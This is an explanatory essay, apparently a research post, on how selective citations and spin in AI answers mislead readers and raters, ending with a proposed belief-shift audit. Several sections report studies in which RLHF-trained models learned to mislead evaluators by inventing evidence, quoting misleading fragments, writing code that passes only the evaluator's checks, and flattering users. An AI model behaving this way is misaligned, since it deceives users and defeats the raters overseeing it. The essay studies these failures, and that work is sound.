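The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so some of these changes may have had smaller effects. The warning about the AI's goal is the most relevant for a reader who wants to allow for selection. Participants who knew that goal in advance had the information that the skeptical reader in the disclosure theory relies on, yet their beliefs still fell by 9.1 points. The AI was usually right, though, so there was less reason to discount what it said.

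In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. An AI therefore doesn't need a long conversation to change someone's mind. A written answer with the right facts may be almost as effective, and many people get information from AI this way.

Participants whose belief had fallen mostly said that evidence and logic had persuaded them, and few mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People don't always know what changed their minds, but these accounts agree with the experiment, which also suggested that facts were responsible.

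The version with short replies is evidence against the simple theory that more claims always persuade more. It had 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. The effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller if each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments. It was instead 2.7 points larger, with a 95% credible interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger, which excludes the predicted loss. The prediction is rough because the political experiments concerned different beliefs. The shorter replies kept most of their evidence and mainly lost the pleasantries, so the facts that answered a participant's own reasons may have mattered more than the total number of claims.

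*Just the Facts* can't show whether those facts had to be true to persuade people. Every version argued against a conspiracy theory, so the researchers didn't compare true evidence with false evidence that was equally specific and relevant. The version without facts also lost citations, reasoning and precision, any of which may have contributed to the difference.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides evidence that people can be persuaded without true facts. In the study, an AI discussed difficult questions about science, logic and probability with students, and argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, right or wrong. When students never learned the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct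 answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% for the AI that had always been wrong and 67% for the one that had always been right.

The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In an earlier test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants had little knowledge to check the AI's arguments against, so a wrong argument could seem as good as a right one. Someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject has much the same problem.

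The experiments suggest that people respond to specific evidence that seems relevant, whether or not it is true. Truth matters mainly because it limits what a speaker can say. Few true facts support most conspiracy theories, so requiring GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect by about a third, and sometimes it could not make the case at all. On political questions, the same requirement would probably reduce a model's effect much less. None of these experiments tested that directly, because Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate but never told one to use only true claims.

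## What does this imply for people who rate AI answers with citations?

If accurate but selective quotations persuade raters as they persuade other readers, training AI models on raters' approval could make such quotations more common. Most of the relevant experiments used irrelevant links, broken links or wrong answers, so applying their results to selective quotations takes some inference.

### Do people reward citations that support nothing?

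*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people using AI models that search the web. A user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, users in 136 countries cast more than 12,000 votes.

The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strength. They then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations. In simplified form:

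log odds that answer A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's feature − B's feature).

A positive β means users tended to prefer the answer with more of the feature when the models were equally strong. For the number of citations, β was 0.209.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited claim with the page it linked to. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large a gain in votes as supporting ones (β = 0.273 and 0.285, respectively). Between equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead in citations on the researchers' normalized scale would win 56.8% of votes if the extra citations were irrelevant and 57.1% if they were supporting. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that users penalized them.

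The researchers note that these are correlations. A model that reads more pages cites more of them and may also write better answers. For example, sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it drew on a lot of search material and 57.6% when it drew on less. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, and others were attached to claims that went only slightly beyond the cited page.

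An experiment can separate the effect of citations on trust from the effect of the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Among those who saw citations, some got links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

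The researchers report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracted 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations. That gain is smaller than the margin of error, which is at least 0.2 points for groups of this size. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations used answers whose citations participants had checked, and it found no significant difference.

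The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to interpret. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. For the checked answers alone to cause the 0.27-point gap, random citations would have had to lower their ratings by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Chance differences between the groups probably explain much of the gap, and a citation that nobody checks can raise trust whether or not it is relevant.

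Participants trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations, but they chose whether to check. People may check because they already have doubts, as the researchers had predicted. After checking a random citation, participants did not trust later answers significantly less.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence about bad links. In this preregistered experiment, 4,927 participants representative of American adults read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Some participants saw reference links and others didn't. Links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect varied by subject and was significant for only three of the nine: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the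 police, and inflation.

Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent more time on the results than those who didn't, so they weren't simply ignoring the sources. Highlighting the passages where the AI had high or low confidence reduced trust, even when some of the highlighting signaled high confidence. A developer who chose the design users trusted most would add links, whether or not they worked, and remove the highlighting.

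The broken links increased participants' trust in these answers without giving them any evidence, though the answers may still have been true. If people often miss a problem they could discover with one click, they will probably also miss that an accurate, relevant quotation is one-sided, since clicking on it confirms the claim.

### What does training on approval reward?

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters approve of misleading answers, the reward model learns to give such answers high scores.

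DeepMind's GopherCite was an early attempt to make answers easier for raters to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to answer questions from Google results and attach a quotation. The software forced it to copy quotations word for word, so it could not invent them. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

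The instructions required the evidence to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". This standard is stricter than ordinary support, and the rating depends on whether the rater is convinced, so a one-sided quotation passes if it persuades her.

Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the roughly one-third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

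Much of this success came from choosing among drafts. On the factual questions, 50% of first drafts passed. When the system wrote 64 drafts from several search results and showed only the one with the highest predicted rating, 80% of the chosen drafts passed. For simple factual questions, this probably made the answers better. On a disputed question, though, the reader would be like someone who sees only three of ten studies, because she would get the most convincing of 64 drafts and wouldn't know if others quoted contrary evidence.

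Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. At least 37% of the answers were therefore judged plausible and supported but not both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

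This shows how much support and truth can differ, but it doesn't measure selective quotation. The researchers' examples come from metaphor, satire and fiction, and the raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues discuss selective quotation separately, as a limitation of their method. They point out that a study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

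They also found that requiring a quotation can favor false answers. If no page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. Omitted evidence can cause the same problem. A model can easily quote a page about a successful trial, but there may be no page saying that nobody has repeated the trial.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on approval. In the reading task, a model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

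The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from judgments of arguments about similar questions. In a third experiment, ten students judged computer programs. The researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

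| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases with little or no gain in correctness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. It uses the result to illustrate how a flawed reward changes a model's behavior. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

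The trained reading models defended wrong answers in several ways. Sometimes they picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and even evaluators who looked up the fragments had trouble detecting this. They also invented evidence that was more believable than the untrained model's inventions, which were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example about open-access journals, the trained model supported its answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained models' arguments were also more consistent than the untrained model's.

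Wen and colleagues did not count how often each of these happened, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from selective quotation. Checking the quotations against the passage would have caught the invented ones but not the misleading fragments.

When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so training in general was not the problem. The time limit probably made the evaluators' task much harder. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters with more time would probably make fewer mistakes, though a cited answer may link to several pages of that length. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current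 models.

Raters can also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on predicted preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A model can agree with users without stating anything false by choosing facts that suit them. People may even prefer the misleading side of an argument, as when participants gave higher ratings to a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories than to one that argued against them.

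### What would a perfect quotation check achieve?

Checking quotations is an obvious safeguard, because software can compare a quotation with its source, but it could still leave a lot of misleading evidence. As an invented example, suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers, each to a different reader. In 30 of them, a false quotation shifts the reader's belief by an average of 10 points in the wrong direction. In another 2,000, an accurate but selective quotation shifts belief by 3 points.

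As in the Facebook study, the total effect is the number of views times the effect per view:

30 × 10 + 2,000 × 3 = 300 + 6,000 = 6,300 points.

Removing every false quotation cuts the total harm from 6,300 to 6,000, or by less than 5%. A false quotation does more than three times as much harm as a selective one, but there are 67 times as many selective ones. A check that caught only one selective quotation in 20 would achieve the same reduction, because it would remove 100 quotations with a harm of 3 each.

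The false quotations would do more harm in total if they appeared in more than 600 answers, or if the selective ones shifted belief by less than 0.15 points. A developer would need to measure how often each kind appears and how much it shifts belief to know which problem is larger.

Adding up points also assumes that many small shifts matter as much as a few large ones. This is reasonable if readers start with widely different beliefs. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers act on the claim once their belief passes 50. A shift of 10 points then changes the decisions of 10 readers in 100, and a shift of 3 points changes those of 3 in 100. The false quotations would change 3 decisions and the selective ones 60, the same 1-to-20 ratio as adding up points gives. But if all readers started at 42, the false quotations would change 30 decisions and the selective ones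 none.

Quotation checks may still be well worth having. After its first stage of training, and without software forcing it to quote exactly, GopherCite reproduced quotations perfectly only about 75% of the time. Many of the errors may have been harmless, but a system without any check could easily have far more than 30 false quotations in 10,000 answers. The example shows only what is left to gain once false quotations are rare.

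Training could also cancel the gain if raters gave more credit to answers with verified quotations and didn't ask what the quotations left out. If that raised the share of answers with a selective quotation from 20% to 21%, the 100 additional answers would add back the 300 points that the check removed.

The programming results show how a model can learn to satisfy a check without doing the task better. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set, but its mistake was easier to find.

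### How much do raters resemble news readers?

Raters should be harder to mislead than people scrolling through Facebook, who have little reason to study a headline. Developers instruct and pay raters to evaluate an answer, and raters can often open its sources. But each of these advantages helps only with some kinds of misleading evidence.

Opening a source helps if the missing information is on the same page. For example, a rater who reads the text around the quotation "remarkably effective" can find out that it referred to mice. If the page doesn't mention a contrary study, she would have to search for one herself, and nothing in the answer would suggest that it exists.

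Comparing two answers can help more. If one reports a small successful trial and the other also reports the large trial that failed, the rater sees the missing evidence. But if both answers come from the same model, they may well leave out the same trial. A rater also may not prefer the complete answer. In Brenner and colleagues' experiments, students who read only one side of a legal dispute were more confident than those who read both, so an answer that presents both sides may seem less convincing.

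The most important similarity between raters and news readers is that they usually don't learn the right answer. In the third experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students relied more on an accurate AI than on an inaccurate one only when they learned the correct answers. In an earlier experiment, students got questions they were unsure about and didn't learn the correct answers. An AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 90% of them on the next question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%.

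Students in that earlier experiment rated how often the AI had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave an average of 3.0 to the AI that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong, but they followed both equally often. Asking raters directly about errors may therefore reveal doubts that don't show up in their overall preferences. In the third experiment, however, students accurately estimated how often the AI erred only when they had feedback.

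The study gives only partial support for the idea that knowing the subject protects people from being misled. Across all four experiments, participants who were 90% confident of their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to be persuaded by an AI arguing for the truth than by one arguing for a falsehood. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. But confidence was not a reliable guide, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-described experts were no harder to persuade, and selective abstracts of clinical trials have misled even doctors.

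Unlike raters, these participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and were told not to use outside sources. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the source and could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet they still accepted most of the trained reading models' wrong answers. But they had only three minutes. Neither study shows how well experienced raters with plenty of time would do.

Hiring more raters would not solve the problem if an answer misleads them all in the same way. Averaging many ratings reduces random disagreement, but if a selective quotation shifts every rater's belief by 3 points, the average is also off by 3 points.

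A developer could ask raters directly whether an answer is misleading, but they may disagree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, two of the researchers independently labeled the tactics in 140 conversations. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 0 when researchers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.76 for false statements but only 0.36 for misleading ones, the lowest of all 14 categories. If each researcher had applied each of these two labels to half of the conversations, chance agreement would be 50%. They would then have agreed on whether the false label applied in 88% of conversations, and on whether the misleading label applied in 68%.

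Part of the disagreement may have arisen because the category combined omissions with distractions, misapplied scientific principles and other tactics. A narrower question, such as whether an answer leaves out a contrary study, might produce better agreement. The conversations are also a poor test of purely accurate evidence, because nearly all of those with misleading statements also contained false ones. Across the four experiments, only 51 of 3,563 conversations had misleading statements without false ones.

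Low agreement makes it harder to choose raters and combine their judgments. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test preferences. This works if the researchers' judgments are reliable, but raters chosen this way may overlook the same problems the researchers do.

When raters' judgments are combined by majority vote, the one rater who noticed a problem can be outvoted. If each of three raters independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing a selective quotation, at least one will notice it 70% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 26% of the time. A developer who follows the majority would therefore miss about three-quarters of the selective quotations. Investigating every answer that even one rater flags would catch more of them, but would also produce more false alarms.

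## How do advertising law and medicine test claims that are literally true?

A developer can test whether an accurate answer misleads people without asking raters for their opinion of it. In US advertising disputes, lawyers show an ad to one group of consumers and an altered version to another, then compare what the groups took it to mean. Medical researchers have done much the same with reports of clinical trials. In both fields, the result depends heavily on what the altered version contains.

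### The net impression of an advertisement

Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an ad by its "net impression", the overall message consumers take from it, and looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An ad is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect what they buy or do. The FTC repeated this test in the Federal Register (2016).

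Under this test, a company can be liable for what its ad implies even if the main message is accurate. One Listerine label printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. The FTC ruled that the two statements, placed together, implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

Companies aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC gives the example of someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be legally deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers," even if the typical reader understands it correctly.

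The FTC can often decide what an ad implies by reading it. When it can't, it looks for outside evidence, such as surveys. A company selling unmarked crafts in Alaska was once accused of leading buyers to think Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers thought so.

Outside evidence matters more when a company sues a competitor over its advertising under the federal Lanham Act. In *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (1999), a federal court in Indiana said the law covers literally false claims and also literally true claims that give a false impression, "as demonstrated by actual consumer confusion". A company that challenges a true claim usually tries to show such confusion with a consumer survey.

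Fruit of the Loom brought such a survey to court in *Fruit of the Loom, Inc. v. Sara Lee Corp* (1987). A Hanes commercial said that Fruit of the Loom T-shirts shrank 38% more than Hanes ones. Fruit of the Loom did not dispute the comparison but argued that viewers would think its shirts shrank by 38%. If a Hanes shirt shrank by 5%, for instance, a Fruit of the Loom shirt would shrink by only 6.9%.

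### A survey with a control advertisement

As an invented example, suppose an ad calls a supplement "clinically tested". This is true, but the supplement failed the test. A competitor says that the ad misleads people into thinking that studies have proved the supplement works, and commissions a survey:

1. The researchers recruit 400 people who might buy such a supplement and randomly assign half of them to see the real ad.
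2. The other 200 see a control ad, which is identical except that it lacks the words "clinically tested".
3. Everyone answers the same questions about what the ad said or suggested.
4. The researchers count how many people in each group took away the false message.

If 32% of those who saw the real ad took away the false message, and 14% of those who saw the control did, the disputed words misled

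32% − 14% = 18% of viewers.

The 14% never saw the disputed words, so they may have guessed or assumed that any supplement ad claims scientific proof. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the true difference is probably between 10 and 26 points.

Simonson (2008), in *Limits and Considerations in Control Groups*, explains that trademark surveys took the control group from experimental psychology and that it is now almost required. The survey consultants IMS Legal Strategies compare the control to a placebo and quote a ruling that a survey without one is "fatally flawed". They also warn that a badly designed control can make the data look more reliable than they are.

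In the supplement example, 32% of people who see the real ad take away the false message, but the measured effect of the words depends on the control ad. Suppose the real ad also has a picture of a doctor, which nobody disputes. If the control ad leaves out both the picture and the words "clinically tested", perhaps only 6% of the control group take away the false message. The difference rises to 26 percentage points, but some of it is due to the picture. If the control ad instead replaces "clinically tested" with "studied by scientists", which suggests much the same thing, perhaps 27% take away the false message. The difference is then only 5 percentage points, and the real ad looks almost harmless.

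The questions can also bias the result. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* tells judges to check whether follow-up questions were leading. "What did the ad say about the supplement?" lets people answer in their own words, while "Did the ad say that the supplement is proven to work?" suggests the false message. A control group corrects for people who would say yes to anything, but not for those who agree only because the question points out an implication of the real ad that they hadn't noticed.

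According to the National Law Review, surveys in these disputes should ask what people think the ad says about a product, not what they themselves believe about the product. A belief-shift experiment instead measures changes in belief. Someone who distrusts all supplement ads may still report the ad's false message accurately, and she would count towards the 18% even though her belief hasn't changed.

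### What courts do with the percentages

Pfizer advertised that Listerine was "as effective as floss at fighting plaque and gingivitis", and had clinical data to support this. McNeil, which sold dental floss, sued. According to Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012), McNeil's survey showed that 26% to 31% of consumers took the claim to mean that they could replace floss with Listerine and get all the same benefits, which Pfizer could not substantiate. The court ordered Pfizer to stop the campaign.

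A court can also disregard a survey because it thinks the ad is clear. Bacardi sold a rum called Havana Club and labeled it Puerto Rican. According to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*, a competitor, Pernod Ricard, submitted a survey in which 18% of consumers thought the name meant the rum came from Cuba or had Cuban ingredients. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the trial judge didn't have to consider the survey, because no reasonable consumer could be misled by the label.

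The judges relied heavily on the appeal in the Mead Johnson case, according to Patterson Belknap, the law firm that won it. Abbott's infant formula had the slogan "1st Choice of Doctors", which was true in the sense that more doctors recommended it than any other brand. Mead Johnson presented a survey showing that some consumers read more into the slogan, but the appeals court would not let a survey change the meaning of a clear and accurate claim.

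In these rulings, the courts were deciding whether to hold the company responsible. A survey can't settle that, because it can show only how many people drew the false conclusion. So the rulings don't show that the surveys were wrong. If the name Havana Club led 18% of buyers to think that the rum was Cuban, it misled them, whether or not they should have read the label more carefully.

A plaintiff may also fail to prove its case even when the court considers its surveys. In a case that reached the Third Circuit (1994), the maker of Mylanta argued that commercials calling a rival antacid the "strongest" misled people into thinking it gave the most relief. Because the claim wasn't literally false, the company relied on surveys and on evidence of its rival's intentions. The trial court found that evidence insufficient.

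### Spin in reports of clinical trials

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers name a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. They usually also record many secondary outcomes. If a useless treatment is tested on ten independent secondary outcomes, the chance that at least one significantly favors it at the usual two-sided 5% level is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A researcher whose trial failed on its primary outcome can therefore often find a favorable secondary result to report.

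Spin means reporting a trial in a way that makes the treatment look better than the results justify, whether deliberately or carelessly. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 study of 71 blood cancer trials, the most common form of spin was optimistic language, such as calling nonsignificant results "encouraging".

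Researchers have counted spin far more often than they have tested its effect on readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on the subject, found only two that tried to measure how spin affected readers' interpretation.

The best known of these is a 2014 trial led by Isabelle Boutron. Her team took 30 abstracts that overstated the treatment's benefit in cancer trials whose primary outcomes were not statistically significant. They wrote a second version of each without this spin, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians ran trials, wrote papers about them or reviewed grant applications.

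According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the clinicians rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so spin probably raised the ratings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints one of the pairs of abstracts from Boutron's trial. The original abstract concluded that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective". The estimated rate of cancer progression was 8% lower with the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The drug trial hadn't shown that the drug was at least as good, so the original conclusion was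 unsupported as well as one-sided. Boutron's trial therefore tested selective evidence and overstatement together, and can't show how much of the effect came from accurate statements alone.

### How the control version changes the result

The rewritten breast cancer abstract restored some facts that the original had left out, including a slightly higher death rate with the drug (35.4% compared with 33.5%). But it also dropped accurate facts in the drug's favor, such as how long the response lasted among patients whose cancer responded to treatment (a median of 19.0 months with the drug and 10.8 months with the comparator). It still reported that responses lasted significantly longer with the drug, but without those figures. Some of the 0.71 points may come from cuts like this one. The clinicians who read the control versions were not necessarily closer to the truth, because a control can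 be one-sided too.

Shinohara and colleagues (2017) ran a narrower test in Japan, *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*. They changed only the conclusions of five psychiatry abstracts, and both versions clearly reported the primary results. The 567 primary care physicians in the analysis rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 without the overstatement. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 0.28 points due to overstatement.

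This result and that of the 2014 trial can both be right, though they are sometimes hard to reconcile. An effect between 0.07 and 0.28 points would fit both confidence intervals. More importantly, Shinohara and colleagues gave every physician the facts needed to recognize that the conclusion was misleading, and more than 60% said they had relied mostly on the results section. Some of the conclusions were only mildly overstated. One included a plain statement that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes, followed by a claim that it might slightly improve sleep and mood.

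Spin had much larger effects in news stories. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, gave each of 900 members of an online patient community one of 30 news stories, either with its original spin or rewritten without it. Nearly all the participants were patients, and most of the rest were caregivers. Each of the three trials had 300 participants and covered a different kind of research.

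| Experiment | Readers | Changes in the control version | Effect of spin on rated benefit (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, 2014 | 300 clinicians | Results and conclusions rewritten | +0.71 |
| Shinohara and colleagues | 567 primary care physicians | Conclusions only | −0.07 (not significant) |
| News about animal or laboratory studies | 300 patients and others | Spin removed, cautions added | +1.7 |
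| News about early trials in people | 300 patients and others | Spin removed, cautions added | +1.8 |
| News about later randomized trials | 300 patients and others | Spin removed, cautions added | +2.3 |

These results are harder to interpret because the experiments measured the combined effect of removing spin and adding a caution. For stories about animal or laboratory research, one caution was that "less than 1%" of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. That figure gives readers good reason to lower their ratings, even if the rest of the story hasn't changed.

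Researchers should leave the caution out of the control if they want to measure how much the slanted wording misleads readers. If they want to measure how much readers are misled by not knowing the base rate, they should add the caution and change nothing else. Anyone who audits an AI answer by restoring omitted evidence has to make the same choice.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary emphasizing benefits, one emphasizing harms, or, as a control, no summary. Compared with the control, each kind of summary moved attitudes towards its own side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries emphasizing harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries emphasizing benefits had no significant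 effect on either.

Comparing people who read a one-sided summary with people who read none can't isolate the effect of the omissions, because a balanced summary might also have changed attitudes. Comparing the two summary groups is more informative because both read a summary. Their attitudes differed by about half a standard deviation, so which side the summary presented clearly mattered. Measuring how far each summary's omissions moved its readers would have required a third summary that covered both benefits and harms.

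### Does expertise protect readers?

The FTC assumes that expertise helps, and it judges a drug ad aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. The spin trials give this assumption some support. Spin raised the clinicians' ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation in 2014, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations for the news readers. But the news stories probably had more spin, gave fewer data and had stronger controls, so expertise may explain only part of the gap.

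The clinicians in the 2014 trial also seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they rated the trials with spin as less rigorous than those without (4.5 compared with 5.1). Yet they still rated the treatments as more beneficial and were more interested in reading the full article. Doubts about a text evidently don't always stop it from influencing readers, so raters of AI answers might mark an answer down for quality and still believe it.

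Peer reviewers often miss spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of papers, and 15% of the reviewers asked authors to add some. Press releases and news stories tend to repeat published spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found the same spin in the press releases and news about 16 of 17 abstracts that contained it.

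Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, reanalyzed the Japanese data to see which physicians judged overstated conclusions better. They counted a rating of 5 or more out of 10 as accepting a conclusion as valid. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 127 (44%) accepted it. Physicians who had been in practice longer were more likely to accept it.

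Physicians who had led clinical research did better with overstated conclusions, but worse with sound ones:

| | Had led research | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected an overstated conclusion | 67% | 49% |
| Accepted a sound conclusion | 50% | about 60% |

If half of all conclusions were overstated, the researchers would judge about 59% of conclusions correctly and the others about 55%. Their experience made the researchers more skeptical in general but only slightly better at telling overstated conclusions from the rest. The 44% figure is also too high as an estimate of how many physicians were misled about the treatment, because the overstated conclusions did not raise the average rating of its benefit.

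AI models can also recognize spin and still be swayed by it. Yun and colleagues gave the 2014 abstracts to 22 language models, and spin raised every model's rating of the treatment's benefit by more than the 0.71 points it added to clinicians' ratings. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet was affected this much, though it correctly identified whether an abstract had spin 97% of the time when asked.

The models also carried spin into their plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Based on these summaries, three models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract had spin. No people rated the summaries, and the scoring models had been more easily swayed than clinicians, so patients might react less strongly. Such a summary could still cite its source correctly, because the spin was already in the abstract.

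## How would a belief-shift audit of cited AI answers work?

A belief-shift audit would show an AI model's cited answers to ordinary readers and measure whether the answers move their beliefs closer to the truth. The proposed design combines methods from the experiments on headlines, advertisements and medical abstracts, and researchers have already tried most of its parts. The new part is to restore the evidence that a cited AI answer left out, and to compare the effect on readers' beliefs with how much they approve of the answer.

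### The four steps

1. The auditors choose questions that experts have settled and turn each into a claim that is either true or false.
2. The model answers each question with citations, and experts list the relevant evidence that the answer leaves out.
3. A computer randomly assigns each reader to see no answer, the cited answer, or the cited answer with the omitted evidence restored.
4. Every reader rates their belief in the claim from 0 to 100. Those who saw an answer also rate the answer.

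The audit must use questions with settled answers, because otherwise the auditors can't tell whether readers moved towards the truth. About half of the claims should be true. If all of them were false, a model that made readers doubt everything would get an excellent score.

In the second step, the experts should list any evidence that would change an informed reader's estimate, whichever side it favors. Two experts can make their lists independently, without knowing which model wrote the answer and before anyone measures readers' beliefs.

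The spin trials showed that the results depend heavily on the control version. The experts should therefore create the control version by adding the missing evidence, citing it in the same style and changing nothing else.

In the last step, readers should rate the answer using the same instructions as the developer's own raters. Otherwise their approval may differ from the approval the model is trained on. After the experiment, the auditors should show every reader the full evidence, since some will have read something misleading.

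Wen and colleagues have already compared approval with known correct answers, and Boutron and colleagues compared health stories with rewritten versions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people in the US rate their belief in claims from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in detail, meaning the number of citations, facts and statistics, and in how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Citations varied together with facts and statistics, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

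Participants in Wu and colleagues' study moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it was on. Auditors should therefore also ask readers what the answer concluded, to tell misleading answers from confusing ones.

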